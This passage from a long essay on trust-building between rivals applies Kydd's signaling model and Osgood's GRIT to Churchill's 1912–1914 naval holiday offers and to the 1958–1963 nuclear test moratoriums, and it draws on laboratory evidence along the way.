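Protection against betrayal also helps. If the loss from being the only one to show restraint falls from 2 to 1, the window stays open until trust drops below about 0.10. With trust of 0.3, the window widens and moves up, from 0.33–0.39 to 0.47–0.71. The first step has to be larger because an impostor also has less to fear, but trustworthy sides can risk a larger one. This result fits Jervis's view that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma.

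Even when a step of the right size would distinguish a trustworthy rival from an untrustworthy one, that size may be hard to choose. Suppose a government believes that trust on both sides is 0.3 and proposes to put 0.35 of the stakes at risk. An untrustworthy rival will imitate the step if trust is really 0.4, and a trustworthy rival will refuse to take it if trust is really 0.2. Martin's entry fee is hard to set for the same reason.

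Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about one another. According to Yoder and Haynes, they argue that the conditions for reassurance rarely if ever occur in practice, because a signal will be either too dangerous for a peaceful state to send or too easy for a hostile one to copy. Kydd's model shows that fear and self-interest alone do not lead to this conclusion, but it cannot show how often real governments find a signal that avoids both problems.

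### Small steps and Osgood's defence

Many of the steps Osgood recommended would fall well below the window. Cancelling an exercise on a quiet border risks almost nothing, and a hostile government that hopes for larger concessions later would gladly do the same. Osgood was right that a large, sudden concession is dangerous, but keeping the first step small for safety also makes it uninformative.

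A defender of Osgood could reply that GRIT relies on a series of small steps, and that a rival that answers twenty of them has done more than a rival that answers one. Kydd's *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000) lends this some support. Kydd formalized the common intuition that trust has to grow from small initial gestures, and found that such gestures could overcome mistrust in a social dilemma with any number of players. He then extended the result to repeated encounters between purely self-interested players.

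Small steps can add up to a large signal only if the final round does not hold a large share of the stakes. In the example, suppose that the two sides split the 0.35 into seven steps of 0.05 and leave the other 0.65 for a final round. An untrustworthy side that restrains itself in all seven steps and then exploits its rival can expect about 0.63, against 0.04 from exploiting the first step. It takes a risk only in the first step, over 0.05 of the stakes, because if its rival also shows restraint, it knows that it can safely wait to exploit the rival in the final round. The seven small steps therefore fail to reveal an untrustworthy side that a single step of 0.35 would have revealed.

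The reply is stronger if every step is small. With twenty steps of 0.05, a rival that cooperates nineteen times and cheats on the last leaves the other side with 1.8 instead of 2. The honest side learns what kind of rival it faces only at the end, when it hardly matters. On this reading, a long series of small steps limits the loss from a wrong guess, whether or not it makes the guess more accurate.

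This defence has a weakness when both sides know which step is the last. A side whose trust is still 0.3 will not take that step, because it needs trust of 0.57. An untrustworthy rival foresees this and cheats one step earlier. That step then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each step before it, back to the first. The exchange therefore needs either no known last step or enough untrustworthy rivals who are impatient and cheat early, which raises trust in the rivals that remain.

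Osgood's rule that steps should grow after a genuine response also affects what a government can learn from its rival's responses. A hostile rival may reciprocate small steps while waiting for a larger one to exploit, so early cooperation shows mainly that the rival is either peaceful or patient. The informative response comes at the first step large enough that a hostile rival would rather exploit it than wait for the next. If the government treats earlier responses as proof of peaceful intent and jumps from a concession on a military exercise to a tank withdrawal, it gives a hostile rival that has been waiting the chance to exploit it. Wheeler's objection that cooperation on small steps does not guarantee cooperation on large ones applies most directly to such a jump.

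Osgood's early steps can also open a channel for signaling, an effect that the calculation of a single step leaves out. Kydd's model always has another outcome, in which both sides arm in both rounds. If neither side expects the other to read restraint as a signal, neither has a reason to send one. Kydd set this outcome aside because sides that trust each other enough would be unlikely to settle on arming when they could do better.

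Two governments that have armed against each other for decades may be less flexible. By taking a small step, explaining it publicly and inviting an answer, a government shows its rival that it now means restraint as a signal and is watching for a reply. The two sides can also practise checking each other's conduct while a mistake would do little harm. The first steps of GRIT can then be useful even if they don't separate the types, provided that a more demanding step follows. A step that is easy to answer tends to reveal little about the side that answers it, so a government may have to choose at each stage between keeping the exchange going and learning its rival's type.

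### Whether faster is better

One well-chosen step can reveal a rival's type, but that alone isn't a reason for a government to take it. Working within Kydd's framework, Park and Robert Trager concluded in a chapter of Park's *Essays on the Theory of Bargaining and Economics of Matching Platforms* (2022) that even where two sides can build trust quickly, they usually do better on average by building it slowly.

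They also found circumstances that favour a grand gesture. The more the sides stand to gain from cooperation, and the more a side could gain by exploiting a cooperative rival, the better it is to start with high stakes and end with low ones. Their example is Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's 1977 visit to the Israeli parliament, which opened with the largest questions, including recognition of Israel and the future of the Sinai Peninsula. In the later Oslo process, Israelis and Palestinians put off the status of Jerusalem and dealt with lesser matters first.

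Rivals can't always choose the order in which their trust is tested. War is an alliance's hardest test, and it may come before the allies have had time for easier ones. Park and Trager found that when a hard test is coming and misplaced trust would be very damaging, building trust gradually beforehand always improves the average result. This supports Osgood's advice to begin before a crisis, although it doesn't require first steps as small as those he proposed.

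In Kydd's model, the two sides also have no reason to hide a wish to cooperate. Real rivals often bargain while they build trust, and a government that seems too eager for an agreement may get worse terms. Park and Trager found that a fully revealing signal is impossible under these conditions. But when trust is low, bargaining can help, because a side that shows willingness to cooperate already puts its bargaining position at risk and so can demonstrate good faith with less at stake on the issue itself.

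Two sides that build trust gradually forgo most of the benefits of cooperation while they are still testing each other. *Building Trust*, a study combining theory with experiments, found that gradual strategies sometimes left the two parties with a lower combined payoff than when each had to trust fully or not at all.

### The laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. Over 18 sessions, the participants played between 24 and 43 games each. For every game, the experimenters paired them at random and gave each player the payoffs of either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy side. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

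In the second round of each game, a trustworthy player got $1 for mutual cooperation and 67 cents for exploiting a partner. An untrustworthy player got 67 cents for mutual cooperation and $1 for exploiting a partner. Both types got 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing if their partner exploited them. First-round payoffs were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as large, so the first round carried between a sixth and two thirds of the total stakes. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent reward and stated how sure they were.

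Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation. In early trials at the lowest level of trust, players had cooperated far less than the model predicted, so the experimenters added the two higher levels. Under the model, trustworthy players should have cooperated in the first round under 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Pairs of trustworthy players should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of them.

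The effects were in the direction Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players cooperated about equally often when the first round was worth 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 times the second, and less often when it was worth more. Untrustworthy players cooperated much less often when the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4. As a result, trustworthy players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes but nearly 85% at the highest. The chance that a player was trustworthy was one third, one half or two thirds, depending on the condition, so an observer could learn very little beyond those odds from a cooperative move at the lowest stakes.

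Players' trust rose more after a cooperative move at high stakes, and they were readier to cooperate in the second round. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, for the reasons Kydd gave. Restraint was common at low stakes but did little to convince the other player, and although it was more convincing at high stakes, few players showed it. This pattern held even when trust was high and, in theory, trustworthy players should have cooperated in the second round without a signal.

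Players cooperated less than the model predicts. With all levels of trust combined, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time at most. Even with high trust, the peak was 54%. With low trust, between 60% and 80% of these pairs failed to cooperate at intermediate stakes, although the model predicts that all of them would cooperate for at least one level of stakes in that range.

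Yoder and Haynes take this as evidence against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust need not prevent reassurance. They acknowledge that the model's window is narrower when trust is lower, so more failures in that condition do not refute its logic. But a narrow window matters much more for people who often miss it than for perfectly rational players, who never do.

Some failures came from excessive pessimism. Trustworthy players defected in the first round 43.4% of the time when cooperating would have earned them more on average, given how others actually behaved. For example, with high trust and a first round worth 0.6 times the second, cooperating in the first round earned an average of 91 cents and defecting earned 65 cents. Dislike of risk may explain part of this, but the players who defected also judged their partners less accurately. After seeing a partner cooperate, their trust rose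 by 0.19, compared with 0.25 among those who had cooperated themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Further experience with the game made no meaningful difference to how people played.

Such pessimism can also deter a player who does not share it. In the simplified example, with trust of 0.3 and 0.35 of the stakes in the first round, the step is only just worth taking, and it stops being worth taking if more than about 8% of trustworthy rivals hold back out of fear. A government therefore has to judge both whether its rival is trustworthy and whether a trustworthy rival would be too afraid to show it.

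Yoder and Haynes conclude that only some people are disposed to worst-case thinking, and that rivalry does not force it on everyone. Offensive realism may therefore describe how some leaders behave, even though it is wrong about what is rational for them. However, the participants were students, and leaders may behave differently. Officials might come closer to Kydd's predictions if they reason more carefully than students, although Yoder and Haynes see no clear sign that their participants, many of them economics majors, misunderstood the game.

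The experiment also did not let players communicate, so they could not explain a cooperative move, announce it in advance or promise another, all of which GRIT requires. Written messages greatly increased cooperation in Charness's stag hunts, but neither experiment measured whether announcing a costly step would increase cooperation as much between players who doubt each other's motives.

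## Britain's offer of a naval holiday to Germany, 1912–1914

Three times in 1912 and 1913, Winston Churchill, who as First Lord of the Admiralty was the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed that Britain and Germany both start no new battleships for a year. He explained himself to Germany at length. Britain had the larger navy and was building faster. Germany never accepted, and many of its officials thought the offer was a trick or was meant for British voters.

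### Haldane's mission and the German navy law

The two governments first tried ordinary negotiation. The Hamburg shipping director Albert Ballin and the London banker Ernest Cassel acted as go-betweens, and in February 1912 Britain's war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin. Britain wanted Germany to build fewer ships, in return for which Germany sought a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war.

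The British cabinet would promise only to take no part in aggression against Germany. *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914* (Langhorne, 1971) recounts that this was as close to neutrality as the cabinet would go, and that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, rejected it as "worthless to our purpose". Officials at the British Foreign Office had feared that any such promise would make France and Russia suspicious. Britain could also learn little about German intentions from the request for neutrality, because Germany would have wanted British neutrality whether it feared encirclement or planned to crush France.

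Haldane brought home a copy of Germany's next navy law, which shocked the Admiralty because it went much further than expected. The law added three battleships to the building programme, but its larger effect was to make the existing fleet readier for war. According to *Additional Number of Men and Boys* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the active fleet would grow from 17 battleships to 25, and Germany would keep 99 destroyers in full commission instead of 66.

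### Churchill's arithmetic

Churchill made his first offer on 18 March 1912, the day Bethmann rejected the cabinet's formula. According to Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, he began by telling Parliament what Britain would otherwise build. Britain aimed to have 60% more dreadnoughts (the most modern battleships) than Germany. Over six years it would start building 21 in response to the 12 Germany already planned, and two more for every ship Germany added. Germany soon added two ships to its plan for those years, which raised the British programme to 25 and the German one to 14.

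In 1913 Germany was due to start three ships and Britain five. Churchill proposed that both take a holiday that year. By not building its three ships, Germany would save between six and seven million pounds and keep Britain from building its five, which Churchill said was more than Germany could hope to achieve in a brilliant naval action. The two countries could do this without a treaty and "without any bargaining".

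A year later Germany had approved its three ships for 1913, so Churchill proposed the holiday for 1914 or 1915 instead. In 1914 Britain was due to start four ships and Germany two. Churchill repeated the offer in Manchester on 18 October 1913, this time proposing that both countries delay starting their ships by twelve months. The historian John Maurer (2014) puts the savings from that delay at £12 million for Britain and £6 million for Germany over three years.

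The table shows what the six-year programmes would have been if both countries had permanently cancelled one year's ships and changed nothing else.

| | British ships | German ships | British lead | British ships for every 10 German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No holiday | 25 | 14 | 11 | 17.9 |
| Holiday in 1913 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 18.2 |
| Holiday in 1914 | 21 | 12 | 9 | 17.5 |

In March 1913, Churchill told Parliament that a holiday would not alter the relative strength of the two navies (Hansard, *Mr. Churchill's Statement*). That is nearly right if strength is measured as a ratio. But he had told Parliament in 1912 that the numerical difference between two fleets is what counts in war, and by that measure a holiday would have reduced Britain's lead by two ships, making the offer slightly generous to Germany on paper.

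### How German leaders read the offer

*Die Grosse Politik der Europäischen Kabinette 1871-1914* (Lepsius, Mendelssohn Bartholdy and Thimme, 1926) contains the German reports on the offer, with Kaiser Wilhelm II's marginal notes. In March 1913, Germany's naval attaché in London, Erich von Müller, objected that a year's pause would give Britain a 33% advantage because it built ships faster than Germany, though he did not explain the figure. He also objected that British shipyards had more work than they could handle, so a pause would let them catch up and give the navy time to find crews.

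Churchill himself drew attention to Britain's overloaded shipyards in the speech that renewed the offer, saying that naval spending would have been higher but for "extreme congestion in the shipyards". The Kaiser noted that Churchill wanted a holiday so that Britain could have its lead and relieve its overburdened industry. A few days later, a member of Parliament complained that some German newspapers were alleging "trickery" (Hansard, 1913). Churchill denied that the state of the yards had prompted the offer.

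In February 1914 the German navy minister, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, told a Reichstag committee that a naval holiday would force German shipyards to dismiss many workers. They were short of work, while British yards were full and also built for foreign navies. If Germany postponed its ships, it would have to build twice as many the following year, and if it cancelled them, the fleet would fall below the size fixed by law. Tirpitz's objections had some merit, since the British ambassador in Berlin, Edward Goschen, privately agreed that the plan was unworkable and would put German shipyard workers out of a job.

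Churchill also changed his position on which ships the holiday would cover. Canada was considering paying for three battleships for the British navy. In March 1913 Churchill said that an arrangement for 1914 could cover the whole British Empire, but by October he was excluding the Canadian ships, any replacements for them and any ships needed to meet new building in the Mediterranean. Under those terms, Britain could have started three battleships in a year when Germany started none. Richard von Kühlmann, then running the German embassy, objected that a warship can go anywhere. The battle cruiser *New Zealand*, for example, had been meant for the Pacific, but Britain had changed its plans. The *Daily News*, a liberal London newspaper, also thought the exclusions unfair.

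By then Britain had given Germany another reason for doubt. When the Canadian Senate refused to pay for the ships, Churchill announced in June 1913 that Britain would start three of its own battleships early to fill the gap. He had just told Müller that he meant to repeat the holiday offer in the autumn. The Kaiser wrote on Müller's report that he would certainly not agree now, and that he would first have to bring forward four ships of his own.

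That report was unreliable as evidence of Churchill's motives. Müller had written to Tirpitz's office about the conversation on 4 June and asked whether he should report it formally. Tirpitz had an officer tell Müller what to put in the report, above all that Churchill mainly wanted to delay or prevent the growth of the German fleet. Müller had made no such claim in his first letter, but he made it at length in the version that reached the Kaiser and the chancellor. The Kaiser wrote "Bravo!" at the end. The ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, had earlier reported that Churchill was completely serious about the holiday, though Lichnowsky too advised against accepting it.

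None of these objections fully explains the refusal. The German navy's long-term aim was two ships for every three British ones. In 1914 Germany was due to start only one for every two, so it would have moved slightly closer to its goal if both countries had skipped that year. But Tirpitz cared most about the navy law, which fixed the size of the fleet and the pace of building years in advance, and a single year's exception could have led to others. Maurer points out that he feared the offer would encourage opponents of naval spending in the Reichstag, where the Social Democrats had become the largest party. German Treasury officials also wanted to cut the navy's budget.

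Bethmann told the Reichstag in April 1913 that Germany would wait for concrete proposals, while German diplomats let the British know privately that they did not want any. When Britain asked directly in February 1914 how Germany would receive a formal offer, the Kaiser told Bethmann he would never agree to a holiday. He thought any talks about limiting arms would end with England disputing his right to decide how large a navy Germany needed.

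### Would a hostile Britain have made the same offer?

The offer was a separating signal only if a hostile Britain would not have made it. But a Britain that meant to use its fleet to bully Germany, or to join France in attacking it, would still have had good reasons to propose a holiday. If Germany accepted, Britain would keep most of its lead, save money and clear its shipyards, and if Germany refused, Britain could blame it for the arms race. Müller gave much the same reasons for doubting Churchill's good faith.

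The offer also exposed Britain to very little risk. Churchill explained in 1912 that Britain would not normally start building its ships until Germany had started its own. Britain could therefore wait to see whether Germany kept to the holiday and, because it built faster, catch up if Germany did not. Churchill offered to hold back only if Germany did too, whereas a side in Kydd's model takes the first step without knowing what its rival will do.

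A holiday would have cut Britain's lead by two ships, which a hostile Britain might have minded more than a peaceful one. But the lead would have shrunk only if Germany accepted, and few people in London expected it to. In May 1914 Churchill wrote that he did not expect an agreement. Making the offer could still help him at home, because many members of his Liberal Party disliked the cost of the navy and wanted proof that the government had tried to reduce it.

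Churchill may well have been sincere, but his offer could not show Germany that he was. The same difficulty arises whenever the leader in a race proposes that everyone stop, because stopping would keep the other side behind, which the leader would like whatever its intentions. Leading AI companies that call for a slowdown face similar suspicion.

Britain might have done better to delay some ships without waiting for Germany, as Osgood would later recommend. It could have put off ordering two of its five ships for 1913 for six months and explained why. However, even a hostile country can safely delay a few ships if it has a large lead, so a small delay would have revealed little about Britain's intentions. British leaders also had reason to be wary. An earlier Liberal prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, had tried to reduce naval building, and Kühlmann thought this had helped cause a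 panic in 1909 about Germany overtaking Britain.

Churchill had some better ideas in May 1914, when it seemed he might accompany a British squadron to the regatta at Kiel and meet Tirpitz. Besides the holiday, he wanted to discuss limits on battleship size, mutual inspections and ways to reduce the concentration of fleets in home waters. Moving battleships away from the North Sea would have given Germany better evidence of Britain's intentions than a holiday, because Britain would have wanted them there if it were planning an attack. Inspections would have let each side check what the other was building. But the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, decided that Churchill should not go.

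### Conflicting aims and an easing race

Perhaps no signal would have worked. Langhorne concludes that neither Haldane's mission nor Anglo-German cooperation during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 could change the fundamental position. Churchill told Parliament in 1913 that Britain could not let any other naval power come close enough to influence its policy by naval pressure alone, and that such a situation would lead to war. Tirpitz wanted a fleet strong enough to make fighting Germany too risky for Britain, which would have given Germany that influence. When a London newspaper wrote that friendship depended on British supremacy at sea, the Kaiser commented that this would make Germany a protectorate.

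If that is right, the two countries were not in a stag hunt. Mutual restraint at the existing ratio suited Britain well, but it would have denied Germany the influence it was building a fleet to gain. Even proof that Britain would never attack would not have resolved that disagreement.

The French ambassador in Berlin told Goschen that Germany would spend whatever it saved on ships on its army, which it would use mainly against France. A holiday that reassured Germany at sea could therefore have increased the danger to Britain's partner on land. Germany also had more reason to worry about whether Britain would fight for France than about four battleships, and the holiday did not address that worry.

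But the German government was divided, which weakens the case that agreement was impossible. Bethmann wanted better relations with Britain and was willing to limit the fleet to get them. In the winter of 1912–13 he persuaded the Kaiser to drop his demand for faster shipbuilding for the time being, in favour of a very large army bill. In February 1913 Tirpitz told the Reichstag committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. The following month Churchill said the two governments were in practical agreement about their relative strength, which he called an "independent coincidence of opinion", as The Spectator reported.

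The race had therefore begun to ease before Churchill made his second offer. The cost of the German army, Britain's lead in shipbuilding and cooperation over the Balkans probably did more to ease it than his first offer did. His later offers may even have done some harm. After the speech of March 1913, the German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, told Goschen he was afraid that the newspapers would start quarrelling about the navies again just when the public had stopped paying attention to the subject.

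British leaders responded no better to a conciliatory gesture from Germany. Tirpitz's statement conceded little, because the ratio he accepted fitted the fleet that German law already provided for. Foreign Office officials suspected that it was an attempt to separate Britain from France and Russia. Grey told Goschen to comment on the statement only if he had to, partly because Grey had heard that the Germans did not want to discuss naval spending, and partly because he feared that Tirpitz would accuse Britain of taking advantage of it. Goschen said nothing while the German government waited for a reply.

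The naval race had not ended either. Tirpitz complained in February 1914 that Britain had built 24 battleships in five years when, by his reckoning, it needed only 15 to maintain its fleet. That spring he asked for another 150 to 200 million marks for the navy, and Bethmann had to resist him again.

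## The nuclear test moratoriums, 1958–1963

From late 1958 until September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested no nuclear weapons. They had no treaty, and the Soviet Union ended the pause with more than 40 explosions in two months. In 1963 the same three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and this halt lasted. It required much less trust than the first, because each side could detect a breach from outside the other's territory.

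### A pause that nobody could check

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from an American test in the Pacific in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and fear of radiation spread around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting its tests.

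This looks like an opening Osgood would have recommended, but American officials easily found a selfish motive for it. State Department analysts thought Moscow probably saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb that required fairly little sacrifice. The United States had selfish motives of its own. President Eisenhower had told his advisers in 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot". In March 1958 a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that a ban would leave the United States with important technical advantages.

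In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could pick up atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would begin on 31 October. All three countries carried out more tests in September and October, including the Soviet Union, whose own halt had lasted about six months. Having just tested, they gave up little by joining the pause, so joining revealed little about their intentions.

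The pause began without any of the control posts, and the negotiators never agreed on how to inspect. In January 1959 the Americans announced that, according to new data, many more earthquakes would look like underground explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the Soviets would see this as "a breach of faith". The Soviets challenged the figures, and they were right, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Its work was so secret that the error took years to come out.

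American scientists also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a cavity, though a ten-kiloton bomb would need one of about a million cubic metres. General Alfred Gruenther, a former NATO commander, reported that many people thought the United States was raising such problems to get out of the talks. Most of the doubts seem to have been genuine, but a government looking for an excuse would have raised the same ones.

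By the spring of 1960 the two sides had agreed in outline to ban all but small underground tests and to suspend those for a time. They still had to settle the length of the suspension and the number of inspections. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit that might have settled both questions failed. In July the Soviets offered three inspections a year, while the Americans and British wanted 20.

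### The Soviet resumption of 1961

By then the American promise not to test had lapsed. In December 1959 Eisenhower had announced that it would expire at the end of the month, after which the United States would be free to test but would voluntarily refrain for the time being.

In 1961 both sides moved towards testing again. A scientific panel told President Kennedy that the United States had no urgent need to test, but his military advisers disagreed, and a crisis was growing over West Berlin. Kennedy approved preparations for tests that would start no earlier than 1962. In early August he told the National Security Council that the country "should clearly resume testing fairly soon", and that the difficulty was opinion at the United Nations.

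The Soviet Union removed that difficulty by resuming tests first. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, it announced its decision on the evening of 30 August, Washington time, and the White House, which had learned of the announcement through intelligence channels, replied about two hours later. The first explosion came on 1 September. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric ban without inspectors, but the Soviet Union kept testing. After the third test, Kennedy ordered underground tests to begin. "They had spit in our eye three times," he told his ambassador to the United Nations. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times as powerful as the largest test of 1954.

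An untrustworthy rival would have behaved like this, but so might a frightened one with no plan to attack. A Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced American weapons programme. The United States had tested nearly 200 weapons by then and the Soviet Union, by the diplomat's count, 70. American intelligence agencies thought the most urgent technical reason for testing was probably missile defence, according to the Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961).

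The secret Soviet preparations damaged American trust more than the tests themselves. In an address of 2 March 1962, reproduced in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that the Soviets had been preparing for many months while the Americans negotiated in good faith at Geneva, and he vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that a few weeks earlier he had demanded inspection for test preparations as well as for tests.

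Kennedy also argued that such a pause hurts an open society more. He said that leading scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place, and that large laboratories could not stand by indefinitely in case another country broke its word. If he was right, the Soviet Union could stop testing for three years and lose less than the United States. In Kydd's terms, the moratorium put too little at stake to distinguish a trustworthy side from a hostile one, because a hostile side could observe it while preparing its next test series.

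American leaders had some reason to feel deceived, but their own plans suggest that the moratorium would probably have ended within a year or so in any case. The United States resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

### Kennedy's speech and the Soviet answers

Shortly before Christmas 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", as American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) recounts. He accepted two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator had suggested two to four, which the negotiator denied. The American position was eight to ten, and Kennedy was privately willing to settle for five, but Khrushchev would not raise his offer.

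Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the West wanted inspections in order to send in spies. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly for getting qualified observers into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev added in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". A government may therefore refuse inspection to hide either weakness or cheating, and its rival cannot easily tell which.

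In January 1963 Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada while talks continued, but he repeated in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) that he had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium". The talks failed. By April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were pressing for tests in every environment, and many in Congress thought Kennedy's terms were already too soft.

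In *American University Commencement*, a speech given in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy (1963) asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union and recalled that it had lost at least 20 million people in the Second World War. He announced that senior American, British and Soviet officials would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. To show good faith, he said, the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so".

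Fifteen months after ruling out another uninspected moratorium, Kennedy declared one on atmospheric tests. But such tests are hard to hide. In 1961 American acoustic sensors had detected the first explosion of that year's Soviet series almost at once. The Soviet Union could still prepare a new series in secret, but the Americans would know if it carried one out. American laboratories could also keep working, because the moratorium did not cover underground tests.

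The Soviet Union responded quickly. According to Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, the authorities stopped jamming the American broadcast of the speech and printed the full text in the two main newspapers. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Five days after the speech, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, he ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The Soviet Union also refrained from testing, though Bunn notes that it made no formal announcement. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis.

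On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev called for a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Until late that spring he had flatly refused any ban that left out underground tests. The negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text before the end of the month. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed on 5 August, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

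### How far the steps followed Osgood's plan

The sequence resembles GRIT so closely that people have often called it a trial of the plan. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). Bidgood found the book listed twice in Kennedy's papers, once as a gift from a man in Ann Arbor, although owning it is weak evidence that Kennedy followed it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

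| Date in 1963 | Step | What fits Osgood's plan | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy halts atmospheric tests | He explains the step in public, and others can check it | The halt depends on what other states do |
| 10–15 June | Soviet Union stops jamming the speech, then halts bomber production | It chooses its own answers, in other fields | Nothing, since Osgood accepted any answer meant to reduce tension |
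| By 20 June | Hotline agreement | The step is small and in a new field | The two sides negotiate it |
| 5 August | Limited Test Ban Treaty | A larger step follows an answer | The two sides negotiate it |
| October | Wheat sale | The step is economic | It is smaller than the treaty and profits the seller |

Osgood wanted the initiator to carry out each step whatever the rival did. After 1961 Kennedy could hardly have promised to hold back while the Soviet Union tested, so he probably could not have made the offer without his condition. Osgood also wanted the rival not to foresee a step before it was announced, but Kennedy's team consulted the Soviets informally before the speech. This may have helped by giving Moscow time to prepare a friendly response.

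The more serious departure from Osgood's plan came in the autumn. The steps should have continued and grown as long as the other side reciprocated, but they became smaller and, by some accounts, stopped.

### Etzioni's experiment

*The Kennedy Experiment*, a 1967 article by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, gives the best-known account of why the reciprocal steps stopped. In his view, the approach had worked better than Washington wanted. The administration thought Western hopes were running too high, the West Germans and other allies were objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. The Soviets had also begun to make their own offers, which the United States had to answer or spoil the new mood, and it feared losing control of the process.

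The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained to the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that Washington had not consulted him and that the treaty might imply recognition of East Germany. Osgood's plan has two players and offers little guidance on what an ally should do when its protector starts improving relations with its enemy.

But the sequence may have continued after Etzioni thought it had ended. The Belfer Center article points out that he missed further steps under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson. Over the following months each side announced that it would produce less material for nuclear weapons, spend less on its armed forces and withdraw some troops from the front in Central Europe. The two governments consulted informally before each announcement, but they did not negotiate the details or verify the cuts. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

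Etzioni was concerned with tension as a state of mind, which gestures can ease without removing any weapons, so he looked for results in the mood of the public and the press rather than in the balance of forces. That is a reasonable way to test a psychological theory, but many things can change the public mood. By September, the White House was campaigning hard for the treaty, so the campaign was partly responsible for the growing enthusiasm. The mood may also have been improving before the speech, since the two governments had settled the missile crisis more than seven months earlier.

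Calling the episode an experiment also suggests that Kennedy's strategy could be compared with others under the same conditions, as strategies were with Lindskold's players. Nobody could make that comparison, because Kennedy tried one strategy once, while several other things were changing.

### Other explanations

The missile crisis is the most obvious rival explanation. It frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's letter about ending tests came six months before the speech. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev had also agreed to the Moscow talks in secret letters that spring, so the speech announced the talks but did not cause them. However, the crisis alone had not been enough. Negotiations failed in January over the number of inspections, and in March Khrushchev was still refusing to change his position. The speech, together with the decision to leave out the tests that required inspectors,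 may have turned a shared fear of war into a treaty.

The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing is harder to dismiss, because it fits the timing of Khrushchev's change of mind. China was developing a bomb and opposed the treaty. In July 1963, Soviet and Chinese leaders were holding acrimonious talks in Moscow while the test ban negotiators were there. The chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the only country refusing to cooperate. The Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador at a party that the treaty would help call Beijing to account when it tested its first bomb.

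With this motive, the Soviet Union could have signed without trusting the United States any more than before. Kennedy had a similar motive and told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints, and argued that China would be more restrained once it had nuclear weapons. So China probably made the treaty more attractive to Khrushchev without making him willing to work with the United States against China.

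The halt also required little sacrifice, so a hostile United States might well have made the same offer. Neither country was testing in the atmosphere when Kennedy spoke, and both had extensive data from the tests of the previous two years. McNamara had advised in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let the United States continue underground tests without worrying about Soviet cheating. He told Adenauer that the treaty would leave the Americans with "an atomic technology which the Soviets will never be able to obtain".

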